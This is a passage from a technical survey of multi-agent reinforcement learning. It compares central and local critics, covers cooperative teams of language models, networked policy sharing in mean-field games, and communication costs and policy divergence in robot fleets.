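In some of the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the extra noise did more harm than the lag. In Dec-Tiger, two agents face two doors, one hiding treasure and the other a tiger, and can listen for a noisy hint before they choose. Opening the right door together brings a reward of 20, while opening different doors brings a penalty of 100. Agents with local critics did better than those with a central critic, which learned to open an agreed door immediately. This avoids the large penalty but leaves them guessing where the tiger is. In another task, two agents had to catch a moving target at the same moment. Agents with a central critic did increasingly worse than those with local critics as the grid grew from 4×4 to 12×12, because the partner could be in more places, which adds noise to the updates.

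On most other tasks, including battles in the video game StarCraft, the critics performed about equally well. From 2020 to 2022, StarCraft was the best-known benchmark for such comparisons. Each agent controls one unit in a fight against the game's built-in opponent. Researchers compared versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that limits how far one update can change a policy. Independent PPO uses local critics, and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a central one. A third method, QMIX, learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a team value. In their review of earlier work in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif and Atif (2026) note that independent learners that use deep neural networks were often competitive.

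Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, again found no significant gap on most popular tasks, but they also pointed out that agents in many of these tasks can already see nearly everything that matters. A critic with access to the rest can add little there, so similar results on these tasks are weak evidence about a fleet in which each robot sees only one street.

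The same paper identified a problem with giving the central critic the simulator's true state instead of the agents' histories, a common shortcut because the state is shorter and more accurate. In Dec-Tiger, the state is the tiger's position, which does not change when the agents listen. A critic that takes only the state therefore gives the same value before and after listening, although the agents are better informed afterwards, so they have no reason to accept the penalty for listening. Lyu and colleagues proved that the resulting bias in the gradient can be arbitrarily large. They recommend a critic that takes both the histories and the state, which removes the bias. In theory this raises the variance further, but the trade-off is usually worthwhile in practice. They also recommend local critics as the default where central training is difficult, for example because no simulator exists.

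### When a central critic lowers the variance

The formulas above multiply each update by the critic's value. Many current methods, including PPO, instead subtract the critic's value from an estimate of the reward that followed. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. When the critic is used this way, giving it more information can reduce the noise.

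*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang et al., 2026) studies teams in which the designer trains some of the agents and the others follow fixed policies outside the designer's control. For instance, a delivery company's robots may have to share the pavement with another company's. The trained agents never receive the outsiders' histories when they act, but a critic could use those histories during training.

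In one example, two trained agents and four outsiders each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if all six choose the same number. In half of the episodes, each outsider chooses 0 with probability 0.9. In the other half, each chooses 1 with probability 0.75. The trained agents both choose 0 with probability 0.8 and otherwise both choose 1. Their expected reward is 0.52 with the first group of outsiders and 0.07 with the second, or 0.30 overall. A critic without the outsiders' histories always subtracts 0.30 from the reward, while one with the histories subtracts 0.52 or 0.07, depending on the group. When the trained agents choose 0, using the histories reduces the variance of the advantage from 0.221 to 0.124.

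The histories can also make the variance worse. If the trained agents choose 0 only 20% of the time, their expected reward is 0.13 with the first group and 0.25 with the second. The critic now subtracts more in exactly the episodes in which choosing 0 is less likely to succeed, and the variance rises from 0.221 to about 0.265. In general, with the same return estimates and exact critics, the extra information helps if

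ρ > σ_V / (2σ_Q)

Here σ_V and σ_Q measure how much the critic's value and the action's value vary with the outsiders' histories, and ρ is the correlation between the two values. The condition tends to hold for actions that the current policy often takes, because the critic's value mostly reflects those actions. McAlinden and colleagues conjecture that the variance therefore falls on average during training, but they have no proof.

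Their experiments support using the histories. Critics with the outsiders' histories did at least as well as those without them in every test, which included a hunting game and a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine. In the hunting game, the histories significantly improved one of the two algorithms with three of four types of teammate. In StarCraft, that algorithm showed no significant gain, but the other improved significantly with all five types.

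This is compatible with the 2021 theorem, which compares a central critic with a local critic that has already averaged out the teammates' behaviour. In the newer analysis, teammates add noise to the rewards with either critic, and a critic with more information can subtract part of that noise.

### Maintenance with a near-optimal plan for comparison

Most benchmark studies can show only which algorithm did better, because nobody knows the best possible score. That score is known for the maintenance problem of Bhustali and colleagues. Each of the problem's four components is undamaged, damaged or failed, and inspections are sometimes wrong. Repairs cost between 30 and 90, inspections between 3 and 8, and a system failure 750. The researchers increased the system's redundancy by reducing the number of working components it needed from four to one.

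To estimate the lowest possible cost, they used SARSOP, a planning program that has the full model of the problem and controls all four components. Because each component's condition is hidden, SARSOP plans using probabilities and focuses on the combinations that a good plan is likely to reach. It also calculates upper and lower bounds on the lowest possible cost, which had not met after 48 hours. In the system that needs one component, the plan cost 50.4 and the approximate lower bound was 43.7, so the lowest possible cost could be up to 13% lower than the plan's.

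The study tested nine algorithms. DDQN and JAC are joint learners. In DCMAC, every agent sees all the information but chooses its own action. IACC and MAPPO use a central critic and agents that act on local information. VDN and QMIX also train agents centrally to act on local information, but they compute the team's value from one value per agent. VDN adds these values, and QMIX combines them with a function that never falls when an individual value rises. IAC and independent PPO use local critics. The table gives the extra cost relative to the SARSOP plan for the best of ten training runs.

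| Algorithm | Four components needed | Three needed | Two needed | One needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN (joint learner) | 0.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| JAC (joint learner) | 0.3% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| DCMAC (full information, separate choices) | 0.3% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| IACC (central critic) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| MAPPO (central critic) | 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| QMIX (combined values) | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 12.5% |
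| VDN (summed values) | −0.1% | 1.8% | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| IAC (local critics) | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 14.9% |
| Independent PPO (local critics) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Average without the joint learners | 0.3% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 10.3% |

When the system needs three components, the joint learners have gaps as large as the others, so the 2.2% average probably reflects the general difficulty of learning rather than separate control. Separate control has its clearest effect when one component is enough. The joint learners then stay within 1% of the SARSOP plan's cost, while DCMAC, whose agents see everything but cannot choose actions together, costs 6.8% more than the plan. The plan maintains the two components that are cheapest to repair and lets the other two fail, while DCMAC's best policy maintains only one.

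A one-step version of the problem shows why redundancy is hard for VDN. Suppose two components have both failed, repairs cost 10 and 20, and a system failure costs 100. If the system needs only one component, the best choice is to repair the cheaper one. Averaging over its partner's two choices, the first agent expects a total cost of 60 if it does nothing and 20 if it repairs. The second expects 55 and 25, so both repair, and the total cost is 30 instead of 10. If the system needs both components, the same averaging gives the right answer. QMIX is more flexible, but it must also rank an agent's actions in the same order whatever the partner does, and in a redundant system repairing is worthwhile only if the partner does nothing.

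Separate agents can coordinate to some extent without messages. In the best IACC policy for the most redundant system, two agents repair their components every five steps, one three steps after the other, although neither has a clock. Every learned policy in the table beat the best fixed schedule of inspections and repairs. In the most redundant system, that schedule cost 39% more than the SARSOP plan.

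### Parameter sharing is a separate choice

The two algorithms with local critics were central learners in this study because their agents shared one policy network and one critic network, which learned from all four agents' experience. They resemble independent learning because each value estimate uses one agent's information. Each agent's identity number was an extra input, so the agents could still behave differently. Seven of the nine algorithms shared parameters in some form and the other two were joint learners, so the study contains no independent learners in the strict sense.

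Sharing parameters and using a central critic have different effects. A shared network learns from several agents' experience, so it has more data for each parameter, and a lesson from one agent immediately changes how the others act. A central critic changes the information behind each value estimate. A team can have either, both or neither:

| | Separate parameters | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
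| **Local critics** | Independent learning, if each agent updates itself | IAC and independent PPO in the maintenance study |
| **Central critic** | Each agent has its own policy, trained with a common critic | IACC and MAPPO in the maintenance study |

Sharing is the same within each pair of algorithms, so the maintenance results can isolate the critic's effect. For PPO, the effect was small and inconsistent. The central critic cut the gap from 8.6% to 7.4% with one component needed, but raised it from 5.3% to 6.8% with two needed. The effect was much larger for IAC and IACC, which reuse stored experience. With one component needed, the central critic cut the gap from 14.9% to 6.3% and made training more reliable. Two of the ten IAC runs ended with costs above 222, more than four times the cost of the SARSOP plan, while the worst IACC run cost 58.6.

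The study does not show how much worse the agents would have done without sharing parameters. This matters as much as the choice of critic for a real fleet, because robots that share parameters have to send their experience or their updates to one place. Good results for "independent" learners with shared parameters do not show that the agents could learn without that connection.

### A joint table in a hunting game

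Atif and Atif compared separate and joint tables without neural networks. Two predators chased two prey on a small grid, with different speeds and, in some versions, limited stamina. A predator could catch prey alone. Independent learners each kept a table for their own five actions. A team with central Q-learning kept one table for its 25 joint actions and learned from the team's summed reward. Each agent on this team averaged the joint values over its partner's five possible actions and chose the action with the highest average.

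Central learning made both predators and prey perform worse. Central learners did significantly worse in 22 of 24 comparisons on a 5×5 grid and in all 24 on an 8×8 grid. Predators took up to 18.2 more steps to make two captures, and prey survived up to 24.4 fewer steps. Central predators also coordinated no better than independent ones when Atif and Atif measured coordination directly, for example by checking whether a pair caught more than its members did with random partners.

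Part of the problem is that averaging discards much of the information in the joint table. As in the climbing game, the low values of bad combinations obscure the high values of good ones. In another version, both predators carried out the best joint action in the table. On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the capture time by 42%, from 40.8 steps to 23.7. It helped little or not at all in the other small-grid settings, and on the larger grid it slowed the predators by 6 to 15% in every setting.

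The likely reason is that the larger table was mostly empty. All the agents trained for 200,000 episodes, but the 8×8 grid has about 11.3 million possible states, compared with 280,000 on the 5×5 grid. In 87 to 94% of their visits to a state on the larger grid, the central predators had never tried the action with the highest value in their table. Untried actions kept their starting value of zero, which often ranked highest because most rewards were negative.

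These gaps also made the results sensitive to how the code broke ties between actions of equal value. Standard code for independent learners often takes the first action on the list, while the central learner's code chose one at random. With this mismatch, on the larger grid and with both teams using the same method, captures came sooner under independent learning in five of six settings. When both methods broke ties at random, central learning was faster in five of six. Such comparisons need matched code and a check of how much of the table the agents have filled in.

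The study is evidence against using a joint table when experience is scarce. It provides less evidence about tasks that need teamwork, because each predator could make a capture alone and the study did not include the version in which a capture takes two predators.

### Teams of language models

The strongest results in favour of a central critic come from language models. In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models to work in parallel. Each model received its own prompt and wrote its own answer. A program combined the answers and gave both models the same reward. They compared a central critic, which takes both models' conversation histories as input, with separate critics that each take one model's history. They also tested a method without a critic, which samples several answers at each turn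 and compares the final rewards.

In the writing tasks, the models summarised Reddit posts and expanded scientific abstracts into introductions. The score depended on the relative length of the two parts, how similar their style was and their use of linking words. In the coding task, one model wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main program, and they had two turns to pass the tests. In the Minecraft tasks, the models had four turns to build a word out of blocks, or a house while spiders attacked. The building scores measure the overlap between the finished structure and the target. All scores are averages over five runs.

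| Task | Central critic | Separate critics | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 95.2 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| Introductions | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.1 |
| Programs that pass tests | 75.2 | 59.1 | 74.3 |
| Building a word | 68.5 | 44.6 | 50.6 |
| Building a house | 52.7 | 46.8 | 50.9 |

Central and separate critics performed almost equally well on the writing tasks, where feedback is immediate and small improvements raise the score. In coding, one wrong symbol can make the whole program fail, so rewards are sparse and change abruptly. The separate critics became unstable late in training, and the team passed 16 percentage points fewer tests than with a central critic. The gap grew to 24 points in the word-building task. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to changes in the partner's policy, whose effects accumulate over four turns. In the house task, players kept 86% of their health with the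 central critic and 44% with separate critics.

These results are consistent with the equal-gradient theorem, which assumes that the critics have already converged. On the harder tasks, the separate critics never converged. The central critic helped in this experiment mainly because the researchers could train it.

The method without a critic nearly matched the central critic in coding but took about 5,000 training steps to become stable, compared with 2,000 for the central critic. It also needs many more answers in longer tasks, because every sampled answer leads to a new turn with more samples. For n models, K samples per turn and H turns, one episode needs nK(K^H − 1)/(K − 1) answers. Two models with four samples and four turns would need 680, compared with eight if each model answered once per turn. Liu and colleagues therefore cut the samples to two in Minecraft, which made learning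 slower and noisier.

A centrally trained team did not always outperform a single model. On the house task, a single larger model scored 55.9 after similar training, compared with 52.7 for the team, even though the single model had only one turn and did not receive the same feedback.

Long conversations also make it harder for a critic to find the few facts that matter. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) adds a small network that keeps a running summary for each agent. During training, the network learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's next action, using correct answers from the simulator. The central critic uses the combined summaries, and each agent uses its own when it acts. The method did better than ordinary actor-critic training on Minecraft, web-search and tool-use tasks, especially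 those with many turns. Because the summaries help both the agents and the critic, the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the critic.

### Which tasks reward central information

The case for a central critic is strongest when reward is delayed or sparse. If the result arrives several turns after the decision, or one mistake ruins everyone's work, a local critic cannot easily separate its agent's contribution from the effects of the partner's changing behaviour. The language-model results show a large benefit under these conditions and almost none when feedback is quick and detailed. However, this evidence comes from teams of two, and Dec-Tiger shows that the noise from a central critic can outweigh its benefits even when agents must gather information before acting.

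A critic is not enough when several agents could do the same job, because the agents must also agree on who will do it. The maintenance agents often failed to agree even when all of them saw everything. A joint learner solved this problem for four components but would be impractical for forty. A larger team would need another way to divide the work, such as fixed roles or messages between the agents.

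Central information can help when agents see only part of the environment, but the benefit depends on how the designer uses it. Teammates' histories usually improved training, while using the true state alone can teach agents that seeking information is pointless. If a robot can already see what matters and its best move rarely depends on the others, as in the navigation tasks of Lyu and colleagues, local critics are simpler and often more reliable.

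## Networked learning: how policies and estimates pass between neighbours

Networked learning needs connections only between neighbours, whereas central learning needs a connection between every agent and one central point. Depending on the method, neighbours exchange whole policies, critic parameters, or their recent states and actions.

### One iteration of policy adoption

*Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (Benjamin and Abate, 2023) presents a method for agents that learn while they work. Nobody moves the agents back to a starting position, so each phase of learning begins wherever the last one ended. At the start, every agent gives all its actions equal probability.

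The robots first act for a while and estimate how good their current policies are. After each step, a robot updates its table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here β is the learning rate and a′ is the action the robot takes next. Because the update uses this action, rather than the best available one as in Q-learning, the table estimates the value of the policy in use, given how the rest of the fleet currently behaves.

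Each robot then improves its policy. For every state s, it chooses new action probabilities u that maximise

Σ u(a) Q(s, a) − (1/2η) Σ ( u(a) − π(a | s) )²

The first sum favours actions with high Q-values, and the second penalises large changes. Suppose a robot drives north or south with equal probability, and its table gives north a value of 6 and south a value of 5. The probability of driving north rises to 0.55 with η = 0.1 and to 1 with η = 1. The theoretical version of the algorithm also rewards policies for staying random, but Benjamin and Abate dropped this term in their experiments without harming convergence.

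So far the robots have learned independently. They now try their new policies for E steps, and each robot adds up its discounted rewards to get a score. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give a score of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The trial can be much shorter than the learning phase, but a short trial makes the score depend more on where the robot happened to start.

Finally, each robot broadcasts its policy and score, and chooses one policy from those it has received and its own. It adopts the policy of robot j with probability

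exp(σ_j / τ) / Σ exp(σ_x / τ)

where σ_j is the score of robot j, the sum covers the robot itself and all its neighbours, and τ is a temperature. This formula is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into probabilities. Suppose a robot has a score of 1 and its two neighbours have scores of 2 and 3:

| Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (its own) | 0.09 | 0.30 |
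| 2 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The robot nearly always takes the policy with the highest score when the temperature is low, and chooses almost at random when it is high. The temperature can change during training.

The robot also copies the score that came with the policy, without checking it, and passes both on in the next communication round. The robots take one step in the environment after each round, so a robot with nobody in range may find a neighbour in the next round. After C rounds, the next iteration begins.

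The theoretical version uses each experience once and waits several steps between updates, so that successive experiences are less alike. This makes learning impractically slow under all three architectures. In their experiments, Benjamin and Abate gave each agent a buffer of recent experiences, which it went through several times in random order. The agents did not seem to learn at all without the buffer, but the theoretical guarantees no longer apply when it is used.

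*Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (Benjamin and Abate, 2026) replaces the table with a neural network, and the agents broadcast its parameters instead. This allowed experiments on a 100×100 grid, compared with at most 16×16 in the tabular experiments. The underlying method bases the policy on the sum of all past Q-functions to keep it from changing too abruptly. Neural networks are hard to add together, so each agent trains a single network and adds the log-probability of the action it took to the training target, which has the same effect as the sum.

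Benjamin argues that messages between particular neighbours are compatible with the mean-field assumption that agents are anonymous, because agents exchange them between learning phases. While the agents are learning, they still affect each other only through the mean field.

### Independent and central-agent learning as special cases

With no communication rounds, C = 0, the robots skip the exchange and the algorithm becomes independent learning.

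Robots can reproduce central-agent learning by broadcasting fixed identification numbers instead of their returns, provided that one robot always has the highest number and the temperature is close to zero. Every robot that receives the highest number adopts the policy sent with it. If there are enough rounds for that number to reach everyone, the whole fleet ends each iteration with that one robot's policy, however good or bad it is. In their experiments, Benjamin and Abate copied the central agent's policy directly to all the others.

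The three architectures share the same learning steps and differ only in how policies spread, so any difference in results must come from that spread. In a central-agent population, the fleet's policy comes from an arbitrary robot, whereas a networked population uses scores based on returns to favour policies that seem to work well.

### How a policy crosses the network

When the temperature is close to zero, each robot takes the highest score it can see. Repeating this step until everyone has the same score is known as max-consensus. Suppose five robots stand in a line and each can reach only the robots next to it:

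| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C | Robot D | Robot E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial scores | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| After round 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| After round 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| After round 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| After round 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Robot A's policy takes four rounds to reach robot E, and the network's diameter is also four. If the best policy had started with robot C, two rounds would have been enough. In a fixed, connected network, a policy never needs more rounds than the diameter to reach every robot.

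One round already reduces the number of different policies from five to three. Benjamin and Abate used only one round per iteration in their main experiments, so their networked populations usually kept several policies at once. The remaining policy divergence affects the theoretical bounds on learning speed.

At higher temperatures, the best policy can disappear. In the first round, robot A compares its score of 5 with robot B's score of 1. It keeps its policy with a probability of 0.98 at temperature 1, but only 0.60 at temperature 10. If robot A switches and robot B does not adopt A's policy in the same round, no robot has the best policy any more.

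Moving robots may never all be connected at once. Suppose robots A and B are in range in odd rounds, and B and C in even rounds. One robot is always cut off, but the links from any two successive rounds together connect all three, so the sequence of networks is jointly connected. Starting in an odd round, a policy from A reaches C in two rounds, while one from C takes three to reach A because it can't reach B until the second round. To guarantee agreement, the links must keep connecting all the robots over successive rounds. The combined network here has a diameter of 2, so two cycles, or four rounds, are always enough for a policy to reach every robot.

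### Estimating the mean field and the average reward

Some policies depend on the mean field as well as the robot's own state. For example, a robot may take the bridge only when few others are on it. A central-agent population in these experiments receives the true mean field, but a robot on the street sees only what is nearby. In the 2026 paper, Benjamin and Abate therefore use the network to estimate the mean field.

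Suppose a fleet has 300 robots in a town with 100 street corners. One robot can see five corners and counts 20 robots there, including itself. It subtracts this from the fleet size, which leaves 280 robots at the other 95 corners. It assumes they are spread evenly, at about 2.9 per corner, and divides the number at each corner by 300 to estimate the fraction of the fleet there. A neighbour then sends counts for five different corners, with 60 robots in total. That leaves 220 robots for the remaining 90 corners, or about 2.4 each. Further rounds of communication bring in counts from farther away.

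The robots send their counts, not their finished estimates. Each robot fills the gaps only after the last round, so it never passes its guesses to others as observations.

This version works when a robot that can see a corner sees everyone there. If a robot instead sees particular robots without knowing who else is at their corner, the robots have to share identification numbers to avoid counting anyone twice. Their estimates also have to spread the uncounted robots over all 100 corners, including those where some robots have already been counted. This makes the estimates less accurate, and the method reveals more about individual robots.

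In mean-field control, agents try to maximise the population's average reward, so they also need to know what it is. In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*, Benjamin and Abate (2025) had each agent broadcast its latest reward with its identification number. Each agent collects rewards over several rounds, uses the identification numbers to drop duplicates, and takes the average. If an agent receives a reward of −1 and its four neighbours receive 10, −1, −1 and 3, it records a reward of 2 for its own action. The estimate is exact if there are enough rounds to reach the whole population. An agent without neighbours uses its own reward.

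Although the agents are cooperating, they score their policies by their own returns. The population's average return would be the same for every agent, so they could not use it to tell which of the new policies was better.

Sending these estimates can use more bandwidth than sending the policies. With 100 corners and five actions, a policy table has 500 entries, and a robot sends it once per communication round. A list of counts has only 100 entries, but the robots need new counts at every step. With one round per step, each robot broadcasts 50,000 entries over an iteration of 500 steps. The robots can avoid this traffic if each robot's own state is enough for a good policy, as it was in the tasks of the 2025 paper.

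### Averaging value estimates

Networked learning is older than its mean-field version. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that may have different rewards and aim to maximise the average. No agent can see another's rewards, so none can estimate a joint action's value to the team on its own. The agents solve this by averaging their critics' parameters.

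Each agent i has a critic with parameters ω_i. After a step, it first adjusts them using its own reward:

ω̃_i = ω_i + β δ_i ∇Q(s, a; ω_i)

Here δ_i is the difference between what the critic predicted and what the agent then observed. The agent sends the result to its neighbours and takes a weighted average:

ω_i ← Σ c(i, j) ω̃_j

The weight c(i, j) is zero if agents i and j are not connected. Each agent's own reward changes its critic differently, and averaging combines these changes. Over time, every critic approaches the same estimate, which describes the team's average reward. Each agent then uses its own critic's estimate to improve its policy.

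One common rule gives the link between two agents a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of their numbers of neighbours, and each agent's own value takes the remaining weight. Suppose three robots in a line have values of 3, 6 and 0 for the same parameter. Both links get a weight of 1/3. The values are 4, 3 and 2 after one round, and 3.67, 3 and 2.33 after two. They approach the average, 3, but never all reach it. Max-consensus would spread the largest value to all three robots in one round, because that value starts in the middle. From either end, it would take two rounds.

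Averaging critics lets the agents keep different policies, which suits a fleet of vans and pavement robots with different jobs. Adoption makes sense only when one agent's policy can work for another. Averaging the policies themselves, as Tan's hunters did, can also produce a policy unlike either original. If one robot always goes to the north corner and another always goes to the south, the averaged policy goes to each half of the time, whereas adoption would keep one of the two policies intact.

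In the method of Zhang and colleagues, agents send only critic parameters, so their rewards and policies stay private. However, every agent must observe the global state and the actions of all the others. This is a much stronger requirement than in the mean-field algorithm, where a robot can learn from its own state, actions and rewards. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) combines critic exchange with neural networks and reduces this requirement. Each agent's policy network uses the agent's own observation to produce an action for every agent. The agent carries out its own action and uses the others as guesses about what the other agents will do.

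Zhang and colleagues proved that the critics converge to a common estimate if they are linear functions of fixed features, the network connects the agents well enough over time, and the critics learn faster than the policies. The policies then settle near a local optimum if the linear critic fits the true values well. The proof does not extend to neural networks, with which this kind of value learning can fail to converge even for a single agent.

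### Ignoring distant agents

In many systems, an agent's situation depends mostly on what happens nearby. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) uses this locality to avoid the enormous table that a full Q-function needs. Its examples include traffic signals, epidemics and wireless users competing for the same access points.

In their model, the next state of agent i depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. The neighbours here are the agents that directly affect each other, whether or not they can communicate. If a traffic jam can spread by only one road per step, a jam four roads away cannot affect agent i for at least four steps. By then, the discount factor has reduced its importance. More generally, changing the states and actions of all agents more than κ links away changes the value for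 agent i by at most

c ρ^(κ+1)

where ρ is no larger than the discount factor γ. An agent can therefore learn a truncated Q-function, which uses only the states and actions within κ links. To update its policy, it adds up the estimates of all agents within that distance, because its actions affect their rewards too. After training, each agent acts on its own state and needs no messages. With κ = 0, the method becomes independent learning.

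The bound always holds with ρ = γ and c = r/(1 − γ), where r is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 10. For κ = 3, the bound on the error is 10 × 0.9^4, or 6.6, which is about two-thirds of that range and too loose to be of much use. An error bound below 1 requires κ = 21. The bound is much tighter if the effects of the system's earlier state fade quickly, as they do in many real systems, because ρ is then smaller than γ.

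Each agent's table grows quickly as κ increases. Suppose each agent has two states and two actions. On a line, 7 agents are within three links of an agent in the middle, counting the agent itself, so its table needs 4^7, or about 16,000, entries. On a street grid, 25 agents are that close, and the table needs about 10^15 entries. If every agent directly affects every other, even κ = 1 requires the full table. Qu and colleagues note that such dense systems need further structure.

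The mean field provides that structure when agents are interchangeable. It suits a fleet in which every agent slightly affects every other, while truncation suits a system in which a few neighbours have a large effect. Truncation also relies on discounting. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) finds that the problem can be intractable without a discount factor, although distant influence still fades in a large class of systems. More recent work, such as *Causality Meets Locality* (2025), still builds on truncated Q-functions.

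| Method | What agents send | What each agent must observe | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy adoption (Benjamin and Abate) | A policy and a score, once per communication round | Its own state and reward, sometimes also an estimate of the mean field | For the tabular version without a buffer, bounds on learning speed between those of independent and central-agent learning |
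| Critic averaging (Zhang and colleagues) | Critic parameters, after every step | The global state, everyone's actions and its own reward | Convergence near a local optimum, with linear critics |
| Truncated Q-functions (Qu and colleagues) | States, actions and value estimates, within κ links | Its own state and reward; the rest comes from messages | A point where small policy changes bring little improvement, with an error that shrinks as κ grows |

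### The load on the busiest machine

A server that exchanges data with N agents handles N messages in each direction, whereas an agent in a network handles only as many as it has neighbours. Suppose a policy is one megabyte and every machine has a 100-megabit-per-second connection, so sending one policy takes 0.08 seconds. A server then needs 24 seconds to send 300 separate copies, while an agent with four neighbours receives all their policies in 0.32 seconds.

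The comparison changes if the whole fleet has to agree. If the 300 robots form a grid of 15 by 20, the diameter is 33, so agreement can take 33 rounds, or about 11 seconds. In a ring, each robot has only two neighbours, but the diameter is 150, so agreement can take 150 rounds of 0.16 seconds, or 24 seconds, as long as the server took. Total traffic is also much higher, with the grid carrying 1,130 policies in every round, compared with 300 from the server. A server that can reach all the robots with a single radio broadcast would be faster than either network.

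Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested when a lower load on the busiest machine saves time in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* They trained ordinary machine-learning models on many computers. In the central version, every computer sends its proposed changes to one server, which updates the model. In the networked version, each computer keeps its own copy of the model, averages it with its neighbours' copies and then applies its own change. A computer can exchange copies while it calculates its next change, so communication adds no time if the exchange finishes before the calculation.

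The two versions need about the same total computation, but in experiments with up to 112 graphics processors, the networked version was up to ten times faster when connections were slow or messages took long to arrive. On a fast connection, the server is less of a bottleneck, so there is less time to save. These results are about communication time rather than learning in a shared environment, because the computers did not change each other's data as robots change each other's traffic.

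The obvious reply is that a network with few links spreads information slowly, which can cancel out the gain. The theory of Lian and colleagues supports this. The networked version matches the central version's progress per iteration only after enough iterations, and this threshold depends on how quickly averaging brings the copies together. One of their conditions requires a number of iterations proportional to

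n² / (1 − λ)²

where n is the number of computers and λ is the share of the disagreement that can remain after one round of averaging. In a ring where each computer gives equal weight to itself and its two neighbours, λ is 0.873 for 10 computers and 0.99985 for 300. The larger ring therefore raises this threshold by a factor of about 680 million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a real system may need far fewer iterations.

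More links speed up agreement but increase the communication load, until each robot receives almost as many policies as a central server would. However, policy adoption does not require complete agreement, since a robot can benefit from a neighbour's better policy after a single round, even if distant robots have not received it.

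## The cost of letting policies drift apart

A networked fleet can improve before all its robots agree on a policy, but the remaining differences make learning harder. Mean-field theory describes a population in which every agent follows the same policy. When agents follow different policies, each agent learns from a population unlike the one the theory describes.

### How identical robots end up with different policies

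Suppose two robots start by driving north or south with equal probability. In the first learning phase, robot A has a few lucky trips north, and its table ends up with 6 for north and 5 for south. Robot B meets more traffic on its trips north and ends up with 5.4 and 5.6. With the policy update that Benjamin and Abate use and η = 0.1, A's probability of driving north rises to 0.55, while B's falls to 0.49. The robots started with the same policy in the same town and used the same learning rule, so their new policies differ only because their samples did. In the next phase they drive different routes and collect different experience, so their policies may diverge further.

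Policy divergence adds up such differences across the population:

Δ = Σ ‖π_i − π̄‖₁

Here π_i is the policy of agent i and π̄ is a common reference policy, which can be the policy of any one agent. The distance between two policies is the largest total, over all states, of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Robots A and B are 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12 apart. The distance is at most 2, so the divergence of a fleet of 300 robots lies between 0 and 600.

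### How divergence biases the Q-function

An action's value depends on what the rest of the population does. The theory's target, Q*, is the value of each action when every robot follows π̄ and the population has settled into the resulting mean field. But a robot's samples come from the current population, which may not meet those conditions.

A trip over the bridge takes 20 minutes multiplied by the share of the fleet that uses it. Suppose the reference policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the bridge. If every robot followed this policy, the trip would take 10 minutes. If the other robots have drifted to an average probability of 0.6 of taking the bridge, it takes 12. A robot that collects samples for a year will learn the 12-minute time very precisely, but it will never learn from them how long the trip would take if every robot followed the reference policy.

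Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*, proved a bound on the resulting error. With enough samples, the expected error in the worst entry of agent i's table is at most

ε + O( 1/√N + Δ/N + ‖π_i − π̄‖₁ )

where O(·) hides constant factors. More samples reduce ε, and a larger population reduces 1/√N. The term Δ/N is the average distance of the agents' policies from the reference, and the last term is the learner's own distance. If all the agents share one policy, both of these terms are zero. If they don't, no amount of sampling removes them from the bound.

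The bound can overstate the harm. If half the robots drift to a probability of 0.6 and the other half to 0.4, the bridge still carries half the fleet and takes 10 minutes. Yet Δ/N is 0.2, the same as if every robot had drifted to 0.6.

### The extra samples for independent learners

Yardim and colleagues used this bound to compare central-agent and independent learning. In both, the agents keep their policies fixed while they estimate Q-values, waiting several steps between Q-updates, and then update their policies once.

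The table shows what each version needs, up to constant factors, to reach a policy whose expected distance from the equilibrium policy is at most ε + O(1/√N).

| | Central-agent learning | Independent learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy updates | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) |
| Q-updates per policy update | 1/ε² | 1/ε^(2+a) |
| Waiting steps per Q-update | log(1/ε) | log²(1/ε) |

With a central agent, halving ε takes four times as many steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier central methods for this type of game had bounds of 1/ε⁴, or 1/ε^(4A) with A actions. Many also assumed that the algorithm could set the population's distribution directly, which an operator cannot do with robots on real streets.

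The exponent a is zero or more and depends on the problem. It comes from the way divergence builds up from one policy update to the next:

E[Δ_(k+1)] ≤ c E[Δ_k] + sampling error

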